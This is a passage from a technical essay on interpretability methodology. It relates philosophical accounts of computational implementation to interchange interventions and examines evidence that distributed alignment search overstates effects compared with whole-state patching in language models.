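Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock only happens to go through the right sequence of states. A real implementation would also have obeyed the automaton's rules in circumstances that never arose. On his definition, a system implements an automaton if there is a mapping f such that, for every rule "P leads to Q", whenever the system is in a physical state that f maps to P, this causes it to move into a state that f maps to Q.

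The rock fails in two ways. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside both a and b. And if the automaton has other states, such as C and D, that it doesn't visit on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that C leads to D.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim against Chalmers. He argues that, over a limited period, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one particular run. Chalmers agrees that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace, but he denies that this implements the automaton. Chalmers's standard is the relevant one for explaining a neural network, because the record of an ordinary run doesn't show what would have happened if an intermediate value had been different. Researchers use interchange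 interventions to find that out.

However, Chalmers himself shows that a freely chosen mapping can satisfy his condition quite easily. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Let [i, j] stand for clock state i and dial state j. We can map [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the successive states of the automaton's actual run. If the run never reaches some state of the automaton, we can map [1, 2] to that state and [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to its successors. With enough dial positions, every rule of the automaton holds whatever the circumstances. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

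Requiring a mapping to account for inputs helps less than one would expect. Putnam claimed that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements any automaton with the same inputs and outputs. His construction fails again because it covers only the inputs the system actually received. Chalmers repairs it by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The mapping then takes each memory state to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs.

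A device that always outputs 0 can therefore implement a program that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The device needs only a dial and a record of its inputs. Whoever constructs the mapping does the primality testing.

The theorem about alignment maps uses much the same trick. It assumes that no layer loses information, so every layer is an input memory, and that the network solves the task, so its outputs are correct.

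### Separate parts

Chalmers then requires the mapping to respect the system's parts. He replaces the automaton's single state with a list of components, such as [a, b, c], each with its own rule for its next value. A system implements the resulting combinatorial state automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct physical region and the rules hold for every combination of component values.

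Giving each region its own record of the inputs no longer works. Suppose an input I turns [a, b, c] into [aI, bI, cI], where aI is the record a with I added. The first region's next value then depends only on a and I, while the automaton's rule for the first component usually depends on b and c too. So if someone changes b and c, the first region's next value will be wrong.

The false implementation works only if each region records all the others, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each record then at least triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, and the system soon becomes too large to fit in the universe. Chalmers admits that such systems are still logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts them as implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule but leaves the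 details open. Lorenz and Tull's mechanism-level abstraction is one way to spell out such a requirement.

The map in the theorem avoids the explosion because a network has a fixed number of layers, so the records don't have to grow for long, and because the theorem's unlimited precision lets a single coordinate hold the complete record. Limiting precision wouldn't do much to prevent this in practice, since a text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 312 bits of information, and twenty 16-bit numbers can hold 320.

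The map does violate the requirement of distinct regions, since each of its coordinates may depend on every neuron in the layer. Chalmers anticipated this case, writing that if an arbitrary global mapping can determine the value of each component, we lose the sense that the system works through interaction between independent parts, and the requirements reduce to those for an automaton without parts. But this requirement, applied to neurons, also excludes the rotations in DAS, because a rotated direction usually involves every neuron too.

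### Implementation as causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, keeps Chalmers's idea that a computation must mirror the causal structure of the system implementing it, but drops his requirement that each part of the computation correspond to a fixed region of that system. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if two steps lead from the system to the algorithm. The first step, translation, redescribes the system in new variables without losing information. The second groups the new variables into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm, and ignores any left over. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which class of translations is permitted, such as rotations or all invertible functions.

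The account must also specify which operations on the system can count as setting a variable of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow operations that fix neurons at certain values, as well as ones that replace the function that computes a variable or change which other variables the variable depends on. But they require the operations to be modular, like ordinary interventions. For example, setting two different variables must have the same result in either order.

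Their example uses hierarchical equality, whose simple model has two middle variables, Y1 for whether the first two objects are equal and Y2 for whether the last two are. Suppose a circuit instead has middle variables D1 and D2. D1 is the same as Y1, but D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. No part of the circuit compares the last two objects separately, but we can still define Y2 as "D1 and D2 agree", and this always gives the right value. To set Y1 to true, we fix D1 at true and replace D2's rule with one that checks only whether the last two objects are equal.

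Under this translation, the circuit implements the simple model. Most people would hesitate to say so, because an intervention can overwrite the circuit's finished answer with the one that the simple model predicts. For example, suppose Y1 is true and Y2 is false, so that D1 is true and D2, the answer, is false. To make Y1 false while leaving Y2 alone, we have to set D1 to false and D2 to true.

Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept this as implementation and don't try to avoid the theorem. If a causal explanation of something tells us how to control it and what would happen if things were different, even a very complicated map provides one. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. They think the feeling that the circuit doesn't "really" run the simple model is about what makes a good explanation, and that a true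 claim of implementation may explain very little.

This is consistent, but it means that saying a network implements an algorithm tells us almost nothing by itself. How much it tells us depends on which translations between the two are allowed. The statement rules out a great deal if the translation must be a rotation of one layer, but almost nothing if it can be any invertible function.

### What representation adds

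One could try to restrict the maps by requiring the variables to represent something. Some philosophers hold that there is no computation without representation, so only meaningful operations on representations could count as interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In the simple model, Y2 meets all three because it tracks whether the last two objects are equal, the output depends on it, and an intervention can set it to the wrong value.

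On their account, a part of a network gets its content from the variable it implements. We therefore can't use representation as an independent test of a mapping, because a mapping that is too permissive will also give the network too many representations.

It is also hard to say when a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network follows the simple model except that it treats one particular pair of unequal objects as equal. A slightly different algorithm with this exception built in describes the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the output as something to correct.

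### Why they turn to prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more we could demand of an explanation than the control that a map provides, when the aim is to explain one fully specified behaviour of one system at one time. But people rarely want to explain only that. They have seen a small sample of the system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after further training, and the task itself is often open-ended.

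For example, suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, in that both pairs match or neither does. If the child has learned the simple model, this ability should extend to pairs of arrows pointing up and down, which requires the child to feed the arrows into the same internal comparison. If the child fails, the comparison represented sameness only for some kinds of objects.

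A variable that plays no part in how a system works probably won't carry over to new cases this way, while one that the system relies on may. They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would answer variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. They expect the right limits on maps to differ between brains and networks, and between tasks.

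### Possible restrictions

#### Respect for the system's parts

An advantage of Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions is that the regions exist before anyone chooses a map. In a neural network, the obvious candidates are neurons, attention heads and MLP blocks. But neurons are too strict a choice, because the network trained on hierarchical equality holds its variables along rotated directions rather than in individual neurons.

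Ordinary computers raise the same problem. With virtual memory, a program's variable may move while a pointer tracks it, yet nobody doubts that the program is running. Chalmers mentions this case himself and suggests a looser condition or a two-stage definition. A mapping that respects parts isn't sufficient for an explanation either, because two different XOR algorithms fitted the same small network even with maps that used only whole neurons.

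#### A fixed class of maps

Researchers usually choose linear maps. Later components typically begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so they can easily use information in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this a plausible rule of thumb.

The assumption that each position has its own linear subspace fails for the small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences. In these networks, the direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude encodes the position. If the same symbol occurs in two positions, both are stored along the same line, so no linear subspace can hold one position without the other.

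Allowing every linear map also admits some that don't explain the computation. Sutter and colleagues made a subject's gender control the number of the verb, used the difference between sums with and without a carry to shift a model's answers by amounts other than 10, and controlled the model's judgement of sentiment through whether a sentence was about food or entertainment.

#### Maps no more powerful than the network's own reading

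A more principled version would allow a map to extract only what the network itself could extract, so that the map couldn't perform computations the network can't.

It is difficult to decide how much computation the map should be allowed to do. If it may do anything the later layers can do together, it could find Y1 in the raw input of the hierarchical equality network, because the later layers do compare the objects. The BERT subspace for entailment is a similar case, since it turned out to hold the identities of the two words. Limiting the map to what the next layer can do would make it harder to mistake a result the network will compute later for one it already stores.

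Even the strict version allows parasitic features. Pythia-1B can read both gender and number, and the only error is in the link between them. A patch both reads from and writes to the state, so limiting only the reading isn't enough.

Sutter and colleagues therefore ask whether the two directions operate independently in the model. They propose two signs of independence. The first is that the directions correspond to unrelated features of the training data. The second is that moving along the direction that separates the inputs doesn't shift the boundary at which the other direction changes the output. They regard either sign as generally sufficient but not necessary. Using the first sign requires knowing in advance what a competent model should connect, which is easy for gender and verbs but harder for arithmetic.

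#### Success on new inputs

This restriction follows from the purpose of explanation as Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, but it can mean two things. If it means that patches must work on new inputs, parasitic features satisfy it, because Sutter and colleagues measured those features' effects on sentences and sums kept out of training.

If the algorithm has to predict the network's ordinary behaviour, the rule about gender and verbs fails, since Pythia doesn't give feminine subjects plural verbs. But this test can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer for every input, such as "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)".

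A thought experiment from the same paper shows why ordinary behaviour can't be enough. In it, a language model is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input, but a patch can now use the extra neuron to control verbs.

Failure on new inputs is ambiguous too. The child who fails with arrows may still have a real mechanism for comparing faces.

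#### Simplicity

The maps in the triviality arguments are very complicated. Putnam's mapping needs a new entry for every minute of the rock's history, and the map in the theorem amounts to a lookup table. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a reason to exclude such maps. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is shorter if there are few exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

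For alignment maps, this means the map and the algorithm together should take less space than a table of the results they predict. The algorithm has to be counted because, as Sun and Toneva remark, every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Using the circuit as its own algorithm gives the simplest possible map and a perfect fit, but we learn nothing from it.

Preferring simple mappings is a good way to rule out lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out the most troublesome cases. In the toy network of the original dispute, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is about as simple as the third neuron, and describing a parasitic feature takes little more than two directions and a scale factor. The preference can also count against a correct mapping. For example, a correct mapping of a computer with virtual memory is complicated because it has to follow all the pointers.

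### Several true descriptions or one

If no restriction leaves exactly one algorithm, there may be no further fact that settles which one is right. Dennett defends this possibility for descriptions of people's beliefs, using an example in which Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he makes just as much money with less work. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, because both predict better than chance.

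Dennett contrasts this with a milder view, which he attributes to Donald Davidson, that two descriptions of someone's thoughts are like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two scales use different numbers for the same facts, so they never really conflict. On Dennett's view, two descriptions can conflict about particular cases. Brown and Jones may predict different actions by the same person, each may be right some of the time, and there need not be any deeper fact that shows one of them has found the person's real beliefs.

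Dennett mentions a similar case in which two people agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as different Turing machines, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. The same applies to the network with one built-in exception.

On the opposing view, which Dennett attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a pattern in behaviour is real only if a matching structure in the brain produces it. Someone who looked at the program behind the dots would find an exact rule for ten black and ten white dots, with the noise added afterwards, and on this view that rule would be the privileged description.

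Dennett answers that a different process can produce nearly the same bars. He scattered dots more densely around five centres, then applied a filter that sharpened the edges. He thinks it can be rational to describe both pictures the same way, even for someone with good evidence of how each was made.

This answer is less convincing for neural networks, because researchers want to explain the process itself. Someone who tests networks with interventions would want to distinguish a program that prints bars from a filter that sharpens blurred dots. Since they can inspect and change every activation, they can also test many more predictions than an observer of behaviour can, and some of those tests will separate descriptions that had fit equally well. Sutter and colleagues take this side when they define a faithful feature as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction.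 They argue that passing the usual test can't show that a feature is faithful, because parasitic features pass it too.

Chalmers's position lies between the two. He expects the brain to implement many automata at different levels of detail, just as one computer can run several programs at once. An observer may choose which automaton to describe, but whether the description is correct is an objective matter. Implementation would be trivial only if every system implemented every automaton.

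In the toy network from the original dispute, the rival coordinates seem to be like Celsius and Fahrenheit. They describe the same states and lead to the same outputs, as long as each description includes all the coordinates. The two algorithms for XOR are closer to Chalmers's computer, since the network satisfies the predictions of both. They conflict only if someone claims that one is the network's only algorithm.

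A pluralist can still reject descriptions that make false predictions. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so if Llama-3.1-8B depended on the carry variable found in it, the model should make many mistakes without it. Removing the variable made almost no difference, though patching it did change the tens digit. A pluralist can therefore reject the claim that the model needs the variable while accepting the narrower claim that patching it changes the tens digit.

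## Whether the measured effect comes from the network or from the search

Patching a subspace found by training often changes the output more than patching the whole state does. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one such direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and on one standard benchmark the typical DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching. This is odd because the whole state includes the subspace. Researchers often treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that the subspace carries the variable, but Tanyel and Ayvaz concluded that most of the excess comes from the objective used to train the subspace.

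### How a part can exceed the whole

Suppose the base and source inputs call for different next words, such as "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure a patch by how much it raises the log odds of the source's word over the base's word, which is the difference between the two logits. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, the direction in which a small movement of the state raises them fastest. A patch along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)d to the base state. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature in the network's response, the log odds change by

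e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

Copying the whole state adds Δ and changes the output by w·Δ. For a full set of orthogonal unit directions d, the products (w·d)(d·Δ) add up to w·Δ, because their sum is the dot product of w and Δ in those coordinates. So the effects of the orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, and one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together push the output in the opposite direction.

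The same holds for averages over many pairs of inputs. Let M be the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The average effect of patching along d is dᵀMd, and the average effect of whole-state patching is the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The largest average effect of any single direction is the largest eigenvalue. The network and the inputs determine M, and therefore the range of average effects that a direction can have, and the search only selects d.

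For a single pair, the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle θ between them is less than 90 degrees, its effect relative to the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1 if w and Δ point the same way and grows without limit as they approach a right angle.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the best direction, at 22.5 degrees to the first axis, moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354), for an effect of 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by (0.146, −0.354), for an effect of −0.207. The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but the best patch raises it. The perpendicular patch has a negative effect only because it lowers that coordinate by the same amount, so the best patch's excess over 1 doesn't show that the network contains anything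 that opposes the change.

If w is (0, 1) instead, we get the minimal illusion from earlier, where interchanging the whole state has no effect but interchanging only the direction halfway between the axes has an effect of 0.5. This is the extreme case, with an angle of 90 degrees, but the same geometry also exaggerates effects at smaller angles.

The disputed toy network lies between the two examples. Its states vary along (1, 0, 1) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the angle between them is about 72 degrees. Patching either the third neuron or the supposedly illusory direction has the same effect as patching the whole state. By the formula, patching the best direction has 2.08 times that effect, so it would change the output from 1 to about 9.3 instead of 5. A search for the largest effect would therefore select neither of the directions the two sides have argued about.

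### What the training rewards

Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which here is minus the log probability of the source's word. This reaches zero only when the patched network gives that word a probability of 1. Networks rarely do so even when run on the source input, so training can keep improving the score after the patch has the full effect of changing the input. Makelov and colleagues rewarded a larger difference between one name's logit and the other's, which has no upper limit.

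An objective can also favour a particular effect, for example by penalising the squared difference between the patch's effect and that of replacing the whole input. Other methods don't use the output, such as linear probing, which searches for the direction that best separates two classes of states, and the difference-of-means method, which subtracts the average state of one class from that of the other.

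If the theory is right, changing only the objective should change how far DAS overshoots. Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the last block's output at the last token, where the right answer is known. The next-word scores depend only on this state, so copying all of it from the source reproduces the source's output exactly, and the patch's effect equals the total effect of changing the input.

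The experiments covered 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks involving grammar, facts, sentiment and IOI, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of them. The typical DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When trained from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss whose target was the total effect, DAS ended a median of 3.0 per cent away from it.

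Two kinds of task account for 54 of the 65 exceptions. One is IOI with twenty names, where the pairs contrast too many different answers for a single direction to work for all of them. With 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded the total effect there too. The other is a set of sentences in which the base's word is "ever". The models already gave this word a probability of less than 1 per cent, so lowering it further would have done little to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

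The angle also predicted how large the excess could get. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, and the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect at that angle. Tanyel and Ayvaz could calculate the angle from the training pairs before training any direction. The prediction was typically within 2.1 to 5.6 per cent of the measured maximum, except in Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits with a curved function that the first-order theory doesn't describe well.

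DAS still exceeded the total effect on new IOI templates with two names in all 13 models tested, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain these results. The excess often disappeared when the new sentences had a different construction, but mainly because no direction could exceed the total effect on those sentences.

Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess because it depends only on which answer is more likely. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations, whole-state patching and DAS both got every test pair right, although DAS changed the log odds more. Where whole-state patching made mistakes, the excess could raise the accuracy of DAS, and in 555 combinations DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching.

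### Effects at places the network hardly uses

At most other places in a network, nobody knows in advance how large the effect should be, because the output also depends on states at other words. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of patching the whole state at each site, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer of the residual stream. They did this for 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters.

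DAS with cross-entropy produced a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that a change of input could reach. The median excess at these sites was 0.14 times the total effect. One example is a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 from a negative review produced 9 per cent of the total effect, while patching along the DAS direction produced 86 per cent.

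Whole-state patching could underestimate the effect of a site that matters only in combination with another. The researchers therefore also measured how much each site added when they copied it together with one other part of the sentence, and used the larger of the two effects as a stricter reference. DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in the best combination. The median effect at those sites was 4 per cent of the total, but about one in ten was larger than 43 per cent.

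All these sites are in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommended as a bottleneck. But a single word's state isn't a bottleneck if the signal can reach the output through the states of other words, so following their advice also requires checking that the signal has to pass through the chosen position.

### Aiming at a different target

In 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS, a version of DAS with a different training objective. They argued that maximising the probability of an answer makes an intervention prone to overfitting. CDAS patches the state in the same way as DAS but trains the patched model to match the unpatched model's full next-word distribution on the source input. This objective penalises an intervention for shifting the probabilities too far as well as for not shifting them far enough.

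When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this objective on the last state before the output, the typical effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total, depending on the model. Individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95, because a direction that best matches a distribution over the whole vocabulary doesn't always produce the right difference between two words.

Earlier in the network, matching the source's output is the wrong target for a site that contributes only a small part of that output. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. CDAS had a significant effect that clearly exceeded that of whole-state patching at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy and 4,354 for the squared error aimed at the total effect. CDAS thus mostly prevents overshooting at the end of the network, but it doesn't prevent a search from finding an effect in the wrong place.

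Using a squared error whose target was the effect of patching the whole state at the same site removed most of the excess. But researchers who use this objective have to measure the whole-state effect first, and they can't then cite the match in effect size as independent evidence for the direction they found.

The excess doesn't require training a direction to change the answer, either. Outside IOI, patching along the difference of means gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. This is good evidence that the excess comes from combining a direction along which the state varies with one that the output responds to, as the theory predicts.

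### The part played by attention

At the last word, the geometry of a single state explains the excess. At earlier words, a patch can also change how much later words attend to the patched one. An attention head computes a score for each position and converts the scores into weights. Raising a position's score by about 4.6 increases its weight from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The contents of that position then influence the output much more.

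Let a be the gradient of the score with respect to the patched state. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, which is zero if the score doesn't depend on anything that differs between the two inputs. Even then, a patch along the direction halfway between a and Δ changes the score by half the product of their lengths, which may be enough to change where the head attends. The patch doesn't have to be unusually large, because it never moves the state further than copying the whole state would.

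To measure how much of the effect depends on changes in later attention weights, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding those weights at their values from the base run. Whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its summed effect. The amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect fell by 58 per cent, and at the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had shown no effect, DAS lost 75 per cent of its summed effect. In the movie review, the DAS effect at "cherished" fell from 86 to 9 per cent of the total, about what whole-state patching produces.

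Holding attention fixed typically removed 57 to 72 per cent of the DAS effect in sentences with words like "any", which usually need a negation, and in sentences with a displaced question word. For subject-verb agreement, it removed only 16 to 26 per cent. The formula for attention scores doesn't explain these differences, since it predicted the share of the effect that runs through attention no better than simple measures such as the length of Δ.

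### Control tasks and the CausalGym ranking

Researchers had suspected that DAS owes some of its success to its flexibility. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks and nine Pythia models. It scored each method by how much its patches raised the log odds of the source's word, using the part of the sentence where the method worked best in each layer and averaging over layers. In the largest model, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42 and the difference of means 2.91.

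Arora and colleagues then tested how well each method could make the model produce arbitrary answers. For example, they replaced the answers "he" and "she" in one task with "dog" and "give". A method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. In the largest model, DAS fell to 2.48 on selectivity, below the probe at 3.79 and the difference of means at 2.85. They concluded that much of the advantage of DAS came from its access to the model's outputs during training. DAS also found effects in a newly initialised, untrained model.

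Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech and, separately, to reproduce labels assigned to words at random. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks is its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5.

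Low selectivity isn't always a reason to distrust a method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked the least selective on a control task, even though other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because the representation may contain information that helps. The control task in CausalGym keeps the original division of sentences into two classes, so the state contains the information a patch needs. The task measures how easily the patch can connect that information to an output the model wouldn't connect it to, and parasitic features depend on the same kind of connection.

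The smallest model, Pythia-14m, shows what is missing when researchers report only the learned effect. The model has to continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", or with "never" if the sentence starts with "The" instead of "No". It is right only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole state changes the odds by a factor of about 1.1 (0.10 in log odds), while DAS changes them by a factor of about 245 (5.50 in log odds). The selectivity of DAS is 1.13.

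Arora and colleagues also reported scores for whole-state patching. Using these published scores, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model. The median ratio of the two scores was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. But DAS was typically more selective than whole-state patching only in the two smallest models.

They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, an error that affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected it and repeated the comparison in five models, the score for difference of means rose from 58–78 per cent of the whole-state score to 96–98 per cent, depending on the model. DAS still scored about two to four times as much as whole-state patching. The error had made the ranking unfair to some of the simpler methods, but it didn't cause DAS to score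 higher than whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the benchmark in six models to test another possible defence of DAS, that it finds better sites to intervene on. Whole-state patching worked about as well at the sites where DAS did best as it did at its own best sites. Nearly all of DAS's advantage over whole-state patching therefore remained when the two methods were compared at the same site.

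One of the benchmark's main findings about the models still holds after the re-analysis. Arora and colleagues used DAS to follow how Pythia-1b carries a negation from "No" through later words to the place where it predicts "any", and whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same route. But DAS alone would suggest that the negation stays at "No" for longer than it does. DAS gives effects of 1.1 to 1.4 times the total there from layer 6 to layer 8, after the network has moved the signal on. Whole-state patching at "No" in those layers gives at most 6 per cent of the total, and holding attention fixed removes at least 97 per cent of the DAS effect.

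### A sentiment direction above 100 per cent

The other published result that Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined is less clear. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes positive from negative text. They trained DAS to increase the difference between the logits of positive and negative words in short movie reviews. In Pythia-1.4b, this direction scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent is the effect of changing the input. Directions found without training on the output scored 62.7 to 73.9 per cent.

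Tigges and colleagues had good evidence that their direction was related to sentiment. In GPT-2 Small, quite different methods found similar directions, and in Pythia-1.4b, patching the DAS direction also reversed 53.5 per cent of the model's judgements of real movie reviews. The score above 100 per cent adds little to this evidence, because their code patched the direction at every position in a layer, and copying the whole layer gives exactly 100 per cent.

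When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 85.0 to 137.4. Across seven models, the range included 100 per cent in six and was entirely below it in one. Pythia-410m had the highest score, 198.8 per cent, and whether its range included 100 per cent depended on a correction for the small number of prompts. The published excess over 100 per cent could therefore be due to chance.

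It is also an imperfect test of the theory. The code trained the direction by patching only the adjective, so the objective never rewarded the direction's effect on the whole layer. The CausalGym results and the direct comparison of objectives are much better evidence that training a direction for its effect causes the excess.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers who report a learned effect should take three steps:

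1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this one. If it is clearly larger, attribute the excess to the chosen direction and don't count it as extra evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

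Another recommended check is to repeat the patch with attention held fixed. It needs at most five patched runs for each test pair and no further training, so the computation required is hardly a reason to leave it out.

These are their results for the movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of the total effect:

| Patched state | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS effect lost with attention fixed |
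|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last word, last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |

"Cherished" ranks above "sweet" in the DAS column but below it under whole-state patching. A ratio below 1, as for "sweet" in layer 2, isn't evidence against a direction, because one direction may carry only part of what the site contributes.

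### What the comparison can and can't show

Whole-state patching measures a net effect. Suppose two features of a state both increase by 1 when the input changes, and the first increase raises the output by 2 while the second lowers it by 1. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1, while copying only the first feature raises it by 2. The larger effect is correct here, because the first feature does contribute 2. The theorem applies to this case as well as to the example with w = (1, 1), so it can't be used to distinguish a real opposing feature from a movement that the search introduced.

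Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one explanation of this kind. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the base and source often differ in both noun and number, as with "senators" and "minister", and changing the noun might have counteracted the effect of changing the number. When they used pairs that differed only in number, DAS still exceeded the total effect by about as much. This rules out the change of noun as the cause in those tasks, but some other feature of plural words could still be responsible.

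For sites where whole-state patching shows no effect, they reply that the output receives only the net effect. That is true of ordinary runs, but it won't persuade someone who thinks two cancelling signals are both part of the computation. Networks do contain parts that oppose each other, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. But near-exact cancellation is even less plausible at thousands of sites than in one MLP block, and the results with different objectives fit the simpler explanation well.

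The check also measures only the size of an effect, so it can't identify the direction along which the network stores a variable. In the toy network, the illusory direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. In tasks with two answers, the difference of means and the gradient at the last state before the output both have about the right effect, although they are typically almost 80 degrees apart.

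An excess also doesn't show that a direction is wrong. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in 2023 has an excess, while the similar direction they calculated from attention scores had a smaller effect than the whole state. One would expect this difference if DAS had found roughly the right direction and then turned it towards a larger effect, though nobody has shown that it did. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction fails the third step.

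Some of the 4,300 sites may matter more than the comparison suggests. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only the last token of each part of the sentence and combined at most two parts, so they would miss a contribution that depends on three or more. The measured comparison doesn't depend on the first-order theory, which is only approximate inside the network. The theory's ranking of sites by excess had an average correlation of 0.62 with the measured ranking, and DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention.

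Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and inside the network they patched only one direction at a time. Their result that the parts add up to the whole holds for orthogonal subspaces but doesn't necessarily hold for the features of a sparse autoencoder, though whole-state patching can still serve as a reference there. They don't claim to have settled the original dispute, because their check measures only how large an excess is, not whether it is an illusion or latent causal structure.

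## Whether a pathway must be at work in ordinary runs to be a mechanism

Tanyel and Ayvaz found thousands of places where a learned patch changes the output although copying the whole state doesn't. One could argue either way about whether the route behind such an effect is part of how the network works, since the weights make it possible but it carries nothing until someone patches it. Philosophers of science have developed criteria for a similar question in biology, where researchers stimulate or destroy part of an organism to find out what that part does.

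### Woodward's ideal interventions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causation by what would happen under an ideal intervention. Moving the needle of a barometer by hand doesn't bring rain, so the reading doesn't cause the rain, although the two go together. Roughly, X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y. An ideal intervention meets four conditions:

1. It causes a change in X.
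2. It overrides the usual causes of X, so that X depends on the intervention alone.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It has no correlation with other causes of Y that bypass X.

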